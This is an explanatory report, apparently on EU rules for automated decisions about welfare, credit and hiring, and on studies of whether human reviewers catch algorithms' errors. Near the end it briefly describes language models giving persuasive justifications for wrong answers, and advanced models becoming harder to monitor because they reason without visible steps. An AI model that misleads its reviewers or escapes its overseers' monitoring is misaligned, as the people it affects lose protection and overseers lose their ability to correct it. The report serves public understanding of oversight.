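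An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency hadn't explained enough. But when CK tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city authority decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had told her nothing more. CK went back to court, where an expert concluded that she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which people got the same value.

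The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The explanation must be concise and clear, and a company can't refuse to give one because its system is complicated.

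The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. In an invented example, the agency might write: "Your score was 540, and the phone company required 600. If you had lived at your address for three years instead of six months, your score would have been 610." If CK had in fact lived there for four years, she would know to correct the agency's record of how long she had lived at her address.

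An explanation like this is much more useful to most people than source code. But CK couldn't learn from it whether the model is harsher on women or immigrants, or whether it makes sense to judge people by how recently they moved. Answering those questions would require data on many applicants.

The court also ruled on trade secrets. A company that considers part of the explanation secret has to give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the court ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. The compromise seems sensible because it protects a company's secrets from competitors without letting the company alone decide what stays secret. By contrast, the Dutch government had withheld SyRI's risk model even from the judges.

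This right to an explanation applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, so a claimant can't use it if the official who refused them thought seriously about the model's advice. Using the right is also slow, since more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the one in Luxembourg.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

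National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were not keen on changing the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early version of their compromise had dropped those changes. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so Article 22 applies unchanged for now.

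Other parts of the package could still matter to people who want to challenge an algorithm. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their own data to defend their rights at work.

### Why a welfare model is high-risk

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Suppose a company develops a model that reads housing benefit applications and recommends which to refuse. A city buys the model, and a caseworker makes the final decision. One applicant is a cleaner whose hours change every month.

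The model is high-risk because the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The list also covers hiring software and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

The AI Act covers a system only if it meets the Act's definition of AI, which requires it to infer from its input how to produce an output. Robodebt divided people's annual income by 26, which involves no inference. The Act would therefore not have covered it, though Article 22 of the GDPR would have.

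There is also an exemption for systems on the list that don't pose a significant risk, such as a tool that only sorts scanned forms by type. The company decides whether its system qualifies. It has to document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The housing benefit model wouldn't qualify, because it profiles individuals, and any system on the list that does this is always high-risk.

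### What the company has to do

Before it sells the model, the company has to:

1. identify the risks to applicants and reduce them;
2. train and test the model on relevant, sufficiently representative data, and check the data for bias;
3. write technical documentation for regulators and instructions for the city, including how accurate the model is and when it is likely to fail;
4. make the system keep automatic logs;
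5. design it so that people can oversee it properly;
6. assess whether it meets the requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and enter it in an EU database.

Afterwards the company has to monitor how the model performs and report serious incidents. The rule about data addresses one problem with Amsterdam's Smart Check, which was trained on unrepresentative data. Amsterdam built that model itself, so it would have had the duties of both the company and the city.

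A city can also take on the company's duties by accident, for example by buying a general AI assistant to write letters and then using it to judge benefit claims. The original supplier would normally have to share its documentation and the assistant's known failures. But it wouldn't have to help if it had clearly stated that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and a cautious supplier has good reason to put that in its terms.

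### Human oversight

Under Article 14, overseeing the model means that the caseworkers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its recommendations, resist trusting it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Australian aged care tool whose results assessors could not override would probably not meet these requirements if it counted as AI.

Article 26 requires the city to follow the company's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker doesn't have much authority if every override needs a manager's signature, or if making many overrides leads to a worse performance review.

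Neither article requires a caseworker to read every file. Article 22 of the GDPR would determine whether the city could let the model refuse people by itself. Giving caseworkers the power to override a model doesn't guarantee that they will notice its mistakes.

### The city's other duties

The city has to monitor the model. According to *Obligations on deployers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, if the city has reason to think that using the model as instructed may endanger people's fundamental rights, it has to suspend its use and tell the company and the regulator. Robodebt continued for years after officials heard that it might be unlawful, so a duty to stop is a valuable addition, though it depends on the city admitting to itself that something is wrong.

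Under Article 27, the city must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It also covers lenders and some insurers, but most private employers are exempt. The city has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the model;
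- which groups of people the model may affect, and how it could harm them;
- who will oversee it;
- what the city will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

A good assessment would mention that a model trained mostly on people with steady jobs might flag people with irregular earnings, like the cleaner, as suspicious. It might then state that a caseworker will check payslips before refusing any of them. A bad one could say that the risks are low and that staff will supervise the system.

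The city sends the results to the regulator but doesn't need its approval. Nor does it need an outside reviewer, which many Canadian systems require. But the European assessment doesn't produce a score, so the city can't use one to avoid its other duties, as a Canadian department sometimes can.

The city must then register its use of the model in the EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the city may not use the model if the company hasn't registered it. This is a much stronger incentive than the Dutch national register provides. But the database won't include fixed formulas, and entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

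### What the cleaner can find out

The city has to tell the cleaner that it is using a high-risk system in her case. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 6 Obligations for Deployers of High-Risk AI* advises organisations to include in this notice the system's purpose, the type of decision it makes and the right to an explanation.

That right is in Article 86. If the city refuses her claim based on the model's output, and she believes the refusal harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the model played and what the main elements of the decision were. The city might reply that the model recommended a refusal because her declared income varied by 60% from month to month, and that the caseworker agreed without asking for payslips. She could then send the payslips and appeal.

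Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, this right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it could be more useful in welfare, where officials usually make that decision. But she has to ask for the explanation, and the Act doesn't give her a new way to appeal, so she would have to use the ordinary appeal process.

### Who checks the company's work

A company usually checks its own model before selling it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act, biometric systems such as facial recognition are the only use listed in Annex III that can require an outside assessor. A company that sells welfare, hiring or credit models examines its own procedures and documents, decides that they comply, and signs a declaration saying so.

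Technical standards are supposed to make this more reliable. European standards bodies are writing detailed requirements, and under *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a company that follows them is presumed to have complied with the law. A standard can require a company to test for bias, but because it has to work for many different products, it is unlikely to specify how many cleaners a housing model may wrongly refuse.

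After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand documents, investigate, and order the company to fix or withdraw the model. People can complain to this authority. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether public bodies can be fined. In a country that exempts them, the city's main worries would be bad publicity and an order to stop using the model.

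Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also get the documents they need. Since the 2026 amendment, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company or the city if necessary. This adds a step, though these bodies keep any existing powers to ask directly.

Self-assessment gives companies the same incentive to be lenient with themselves as it gives Canadian departments. But the AI Act is stricter than Canada's directive, because the regulator is separate from the company and can impose penalties. The Act's effect will depend on how many models regulators inspect. If they mostly wait for complaints, as New York City did with its hiring law, few companies will face much risk of a penalty.

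### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

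For some public systems, the delay is longer than the change in the main date. The Act gives public bodies until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems into line if those systems were in use before the main duties start. Moving the start date back therefore lets more systems qualify for the 2030 deadline. The table assumes that nobody significantly changes a model's design.

| When a city starts using a new welfare model | Deadline under the original Act | Deadline now |
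|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| September 2026 | Immediately | 2 August 2030 |
| January 2028 | Immediately | Immediately |

The delay for the model launched in September 2026 has grown from 16 months to almost four years. The rules are even more lenient for private companies. An employer's existing CV-sorting software may never have to comply if its design stays the same, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of it. This gives vendors a reason to launch products before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning them, even when a redesign would make them fairer.

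The amendment made several other changes that affect public bodies:

- **Impact assessments:** a city can reuse relevant parts of the assessment it already has to make under data protection law, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire.
- **Staff training:** organisations must support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.
- **Exempt systems:** a company that considers its listed system low-risk no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds in the EU database.
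- **Bias testing:** organisations that use AI, as well as those that build it, may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, if no other data would do.

The last of these is a real improvement, because a city can't easily discover that its model wrongly refuses people from one ethnic group if it isn't allowed to know who belongs to that group. The city must protect the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and not pass them to anyone else. Outside researchers would therefore probably need an arrangement like Amsterdam's, in which officials ran the journalists' tests. The amendment permits organisations using AI to do such testing but doesn't require it.

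The 2026 change to published grounds is harder to defend. A company that has already documented its reasons needs little work to write a short summary of them, and outsiders could have used the summaries to spot companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for the delay was that the EU wasn't ready. The standards were late, and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not yet in place. Without standards, the company selling the housing model would have had to guess what counts as sufficiently accurate or representative. It might have paid consultants to design tests, then had to redo them when the standards arrived. The amendment's preamble says that the added costs of keeping the original date would have outweighed the benefits.

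There was also political pressure to help European business. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought too much regulation was holding back AI in industry. Large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time.

Opponents think the delay will harm people. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) argues that the EU weakened the Act before its key safeguards had fully applied, using weak evidence and a rushed process. Meanwhile, agencies can keep introducing models without telling applicants about them or assessing their effects on fundamental rights.

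The case for delaying the company's technical duties is fairly strong, but the case for delaying the city's is much weaker. The city doesn't need a European standard to tell a cleaner that a model assessed her claim, or to write down who might be harmed. It would struggle to complete some of its assessment without the company's documentation, but it could have started. The amendment nevertheless postponed both sets of duties. Keeping at least the duty of notice would have required very little work.

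Some critics think the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who had already argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face almost the same burden in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026. Raposo and EDRi want opposite things, but their descriptions are compatible. The duties are mostly intact, and people will have to wait longer to benefit from them.

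### What applies at the end of 2026

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
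| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk uses such as welfare, hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Most duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public bodies' existing high-risk systems |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the amendment did not suspend the duties that already applied. Of these, the ban on social scoring is the most relevant to welfare. It prohibits organisations from using AI to rate people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. An agency that cut people's housing benefit because of their social media posts could break this rule, but one that used an ordinary model to compare declared income with tax records probably wouldn't.

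The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only three sections of a different chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed until December 2027. A claimant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face a dispute over whether any system is legally high-risk yet. For now, the GDPR gives her a stronger basis for a claim, provided that no human played a meaningful part in the decision.

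### The Council of Europe's convention

Countries outside the EU can join a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and also produced the human rights convention used against SyRI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign.

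Signatories must ratify the treaty to be bound by it. It takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and fewer than five had ratified it by the autumn of 2025.

The treaty requires governments to assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, and to give people enough information to challenge decisions that significantly affect them. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each government choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. It has no court of its own. The cleaner couldn't take her city to the European Court of Human Rights for breaking this treaty, although she could rely on the older convention, as the Dutch campaigners did. Inside the EU, the treaty would add little to the AI Act. It could matter more in a country that has no comparable law, if that country ratifies it and then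 passes legislation to carry it out.

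## Whether human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes

Many rules on algorithms, including Canada's directive and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, rely on a person who can overrule the software. These rules protect claimants only if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong. Experiments on this have been fairly discouraging, although reviewers have done better in some settings than their critics would expect.

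### Three ways to require a human

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. They included 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight guidance documents, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. The policies took three approaches:

| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's main objection |
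|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can have an official rubber-stamp the output |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to override the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful" precisely |

The EU's highest court has since weakened rubber-stamping as a defence in its ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores. The other two objections depend on how people behave when software advises them. Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers should generally have the authority to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that most officials in high-stakes settings already have that authority, that explanations can increase people's trust in bad advice,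 and that training reduces but does not eliminate over-reliance on software.

Green also thinks these policies can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, the commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score can't change any sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it can, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

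A human reviewer also gives managers someone to blame. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software companies and the police chief both blamed the officers who had used it. The chief called the investigation "sloppy", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did make a serious mistake, but their superiors had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

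### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Reviewers can trust software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to software even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the software gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject software's advice even when it is right.

Suppose a model recommends whether to approve 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. The next table compares a caseworker who accepts every recommendation with two who each override 100, one choosing at random and the other with some skill.

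| Caseworker | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overturned | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides with some skill | 60 | 40 | 80 |

Overriding a yes-or-no recommendation improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases they change. Some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful review. An agency that counted only overrides would rate the last two caseworkers equally, although one of them left more than twice as many errors.

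A reviewer can also accept an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype and question it otherwise, which researchers call selective adherence. This can be hard to spot because the reviewer appears to exercise independent judgement.

### Experiments with Dutch citizens, civil servants and police

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. They gave 605 people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People didn't defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people had the same result. Participants may still have trusted both too much.

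The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade over time.

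Dutch police officers were more selective. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these might well use their experience to spot and reject a bad recommendation, but they would also reject good ones that conflict with their prejudices.

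### A test of discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct software that they knew could discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the experiment, which ran in 2023:

1. They recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return.
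2. They trained models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both facts.
3. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no software, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

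The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from causing discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Even before seeing any advice, Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians Italian ones, and some participants overrode the fair model to suit such preferences.

In a conference summary, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that reviewers followed the advice 55% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen between two applicants at random. Advice can evidently spread discrimination even among reviewers who often ignore it.

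The payment scheme may have influenced these results. Participants earned more if their chosen applicant did well, and the generic hiring model was correct about 91% of the time in the researchers' tests, compared with 85% for the fair one. A professional might therefore have followed discriminatory advice to make money. But real employers and banks have a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

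EU Policy Lab (2025), writing for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This finding is awkward for the Commission because the AI Act relies on human oversight as one of its protections.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

To find out how a score affects real decisions rather than those of laboratory participants, researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

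*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff gave the judge the algorithm's assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit. In the first year's 1,891 cases, the assessment made almost no difference to how many people the judge released without cash bail. The judge released 705 of the 943 people whose cases came without an assessment and 705 of the 948 whose cases came with one. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

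It is harder to tell whether the decisions became more accurate. If a defendant stays in jail because they can't pay bail, nobody learns whether they would have committed a crime if released. Randomisation provides a way around this problem, because the two groups of defendants should be alike on average. Suppose the judge releases 750 of 1,000 people in each group:

| | Without the score | With the score |
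|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 200 | 180 |
| Released and not rearrested | 550 | 570 |
| Given bail unnecessarily | N − 550 | N − 570 |
| **Total errors** | **N − 350** | **N − 390** |

N is the unknown number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. It cancels out when the researchers subtract one total from the other, so they can conclude that the score prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases without knowing how many errors the judge made in total.

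In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed real data on a judge's decisions made with and without an algorithm's assessment. The judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendations in 75.5% of cases with the assessment and 69.9% without it, but seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate.

They also estimated what would have happened if decisions had followed the assessment alone. It would have made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, particularly by requiring bail from people who would not have offended. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge. The judge did better than the assessment would have done alone while rejecting its recommendation in about a quarter to a third of cases, which is important evidence against Green's view that people usually override algorithms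 in harmful ways.

### A second trial in Utah

The same assessment had a different effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 9,855 cases in four counties there. Utah's judges were much harsher than the assessment, whereas Wisconsin's judge had been more lenient. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the assessment, judges required cash bail when it would have recommended release. With the assessment, the figure fell to 46.1%. Among defendants for whom the assessment recommended release, the share that judges released without bail rose from about 20% to 28%.

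Judges rejected most recommendations to release people. If the recommendations were right, judges showed algorithm aversion on a large scale and many defendants faced bail unnecessarily, but a low risk score doesn't establish that bail was unnecessary.

A risk score estimates what a person will do if released, but not how bail would change it. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of rearrest if released. The score treats them alike, even if bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10% and leave the second's unchanged. Imai, Shin and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would also include what is likely to happen if the judge intervenes and how bad each outcome would be.

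Whether the assessment improved Utah's decisions depends on how someone weighs these outcomes. The more harmful they consider cash bail itself, the better judges' decisions with the assessment look. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime could reach a different conclusion.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies measure different things. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes laboratory studies that compare people's predictions with and without a score, and observational studies that compare court decisions before and after a score was introduced. Wrong predictions are easy to identify in laboratory studies, but no real defendants are involved. Observational studies examine real decisions, though other things may also have changed when the score was introduced. Trials like those in Wisconsin and Utah avoid both problems, but they are rare.

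The reviewers also had different information. Wisconsin's judge sometimes heard from lawyers about a defendant's job, family and ties to the area, none of which the assessment considered. Utah's judges decided from files without a hearing. In the European experiment, the models used only facts that the professionals could also see, so the professionals had little independent basis for correcting them. Reviewers probably add most when they know something the software doesn't.

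Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement. Green cites research in which London police believed facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors in a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home.

Feedback may explain some of the difference, because reviewers can't learn which recommendations to distrust without finding out which were wrong. An officer who stops the wrong person can discover the mistake within minutes, while a caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefit may never find out unless the claimant appeals. Even so, quick feedback evidently didn't make London's officers sceptical enough.

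Time pressure probably matters too, but these experiments did not vary it. A caseworker with 60 files to review in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm a recommendation but not to call an employer about a missing payslip. An agency should therefore be wary of applying results from unhurried volunteers to its own staff.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring model that satisfies its provider's statistical measure of fairness. European discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition than on such measures, so a reviewer may have to reject a recommendation that the provider considers fair. It is unreasonable to expect a recruiter to decide alone, several times a day, whether such a recommendation is a mistake.

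### Advice from a language model

Most of this evidence concerns scores and short recommendations, and it may not carry over to language models, which can write a paragraph of reasons for each decision. For example, a model might advise a caseworker to refuse a cleaner's housing benefit because "her declared income doesn't match her fixed monthly contract". This reason is more useful than a score of 0.72, because the caseworker can open the contract and see that the cleaner's hours aren't fixed.

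But the reasons may persuade a caseworker who doesn't check them. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, including one where the explanations had no connection to how the algorithm worked. Language models could make this worse, since they can write a plausible justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In the Dutch police experiment, however, explanations had no effect on trust, so this may not always happen.

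A written justification from the model also makes the caseworker's work harder to audit, because the caseworker can copy it into the refusal letter and the file will appear to contain careful human reasoning. The cleaner would get an explanation, possibly without anyone having considered whether it was true.

Overseers cannot count on reading a model's intermediate reasoning to find out how it reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this method is becoming less dependable, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

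One possible remedy is for caseworkers to record their own decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Green cites evidence that this can improve how people use algorithms. It would take more time than only checking the advice, so an agency that bought the algorithm to save staff time might resist it. But the agency would learn how often caseworkers change their decisions after seeing the advice, and could check whether those changes were improvements.

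In some tasks, reviewers could do better by seeing the algorithm's suggestions first. In research on recruiting software, recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer to women and men than the software's own. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. Those recruiters could add people to a list, whereas a caseworker has to accept or reject a claim, so the best order may depend on the task.

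### Green's alternative

Green wants agencies to prove that a system and its human oversight work before they use it. For important decisions, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. The agency checks that the use isn't one that should be banned however accurate it is. Green puts facial recognition by police in this category.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision requires and how reliable the algorithm is.
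3. It tests whether people make better decisions with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, in a laboratory.
4. It publishes its evidence, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system.
5. If the system goes ahead, the agency monitors how staff use it, including whether they override it more often for some racial groups.

If a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would leave the decision entirely to people. If it requires little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, software could make most decisions, and too much human intervention might make the results worse. In the remaining cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless research showed that it helped them.

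Green's model for public approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it in public before deciding whether to allow the technology. National agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

Publishing tests of how well staff catch a model's errors would move responsibility from the caseworker to the managers who chose the system. If a housing agency had published results showing that its staff missed most of a model's errors, it could hardly blame a caseworker for missing another one.

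### The cost of testing and the case for individual review

Good tests can be expensive. Suppose caseworkers make errors in 10% of claims, and an agency wants to know whether a model reduces this to 8%. It would need about 3,200 decisions with the model and another 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Someone would also have to establish the right answer in every case. A large ministry could do this, but a small town might struggle.

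Agencies can't simply rely on each other's results. The same assessment left a Wisconsin judge's rate of release almost unchanged but made Utah's judges noticeably more lenient. Laboratory results may also not carry over to real decisions, since staff may be more careful when they know that researchers are watching.

A cheaper test would be to add 200 old files with known errors to the caseworkers' ordinary queue, without sending letters to the claimants. If the caseworkers caught only 60 of the errors, the agency would know that its oversight was poor. The agency would also need to include files in which the model was right, to count unnecessary overrides.

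Public approval is a less reliable safeguard than testing. Voters may support a harsh system if they don't expect to be investigated, and Robodebt's ministers openly promoted their campaign against welfare debt. Public comments can also come mostly from organisations with the time and money to write them. Publishing the evidence would help claimants and their lawyers even if the elected body made a bad decision.

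The best argument for case-by-case review is that no test before launch can cover every claimant. A model may work well on average and still misread the records of someone who has just left an abusive partner or whose employer entered the wrong tax number. A caseworker who can speak to that person may be able to correct the error immediately. A ban on overrides, like the one Australia imposed with its aged care tool, would prevent the caseworker from doing so.

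Green doesn't propose removing reviewers. An agency can let caseworkers override a model but not count this as a safeguard until it has evidence that they use the power well. Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers and showed that an agency can measure its own staff's mistakes.

Agencies should also compare the cost of testing human review with the cost of doing it. If caseworkers spend ten minutes on each of 30,000 recommendations a year, the review takes 5,000 hours, about three people's working time. An agency that can fund this every year probably has the money to test whether reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes.
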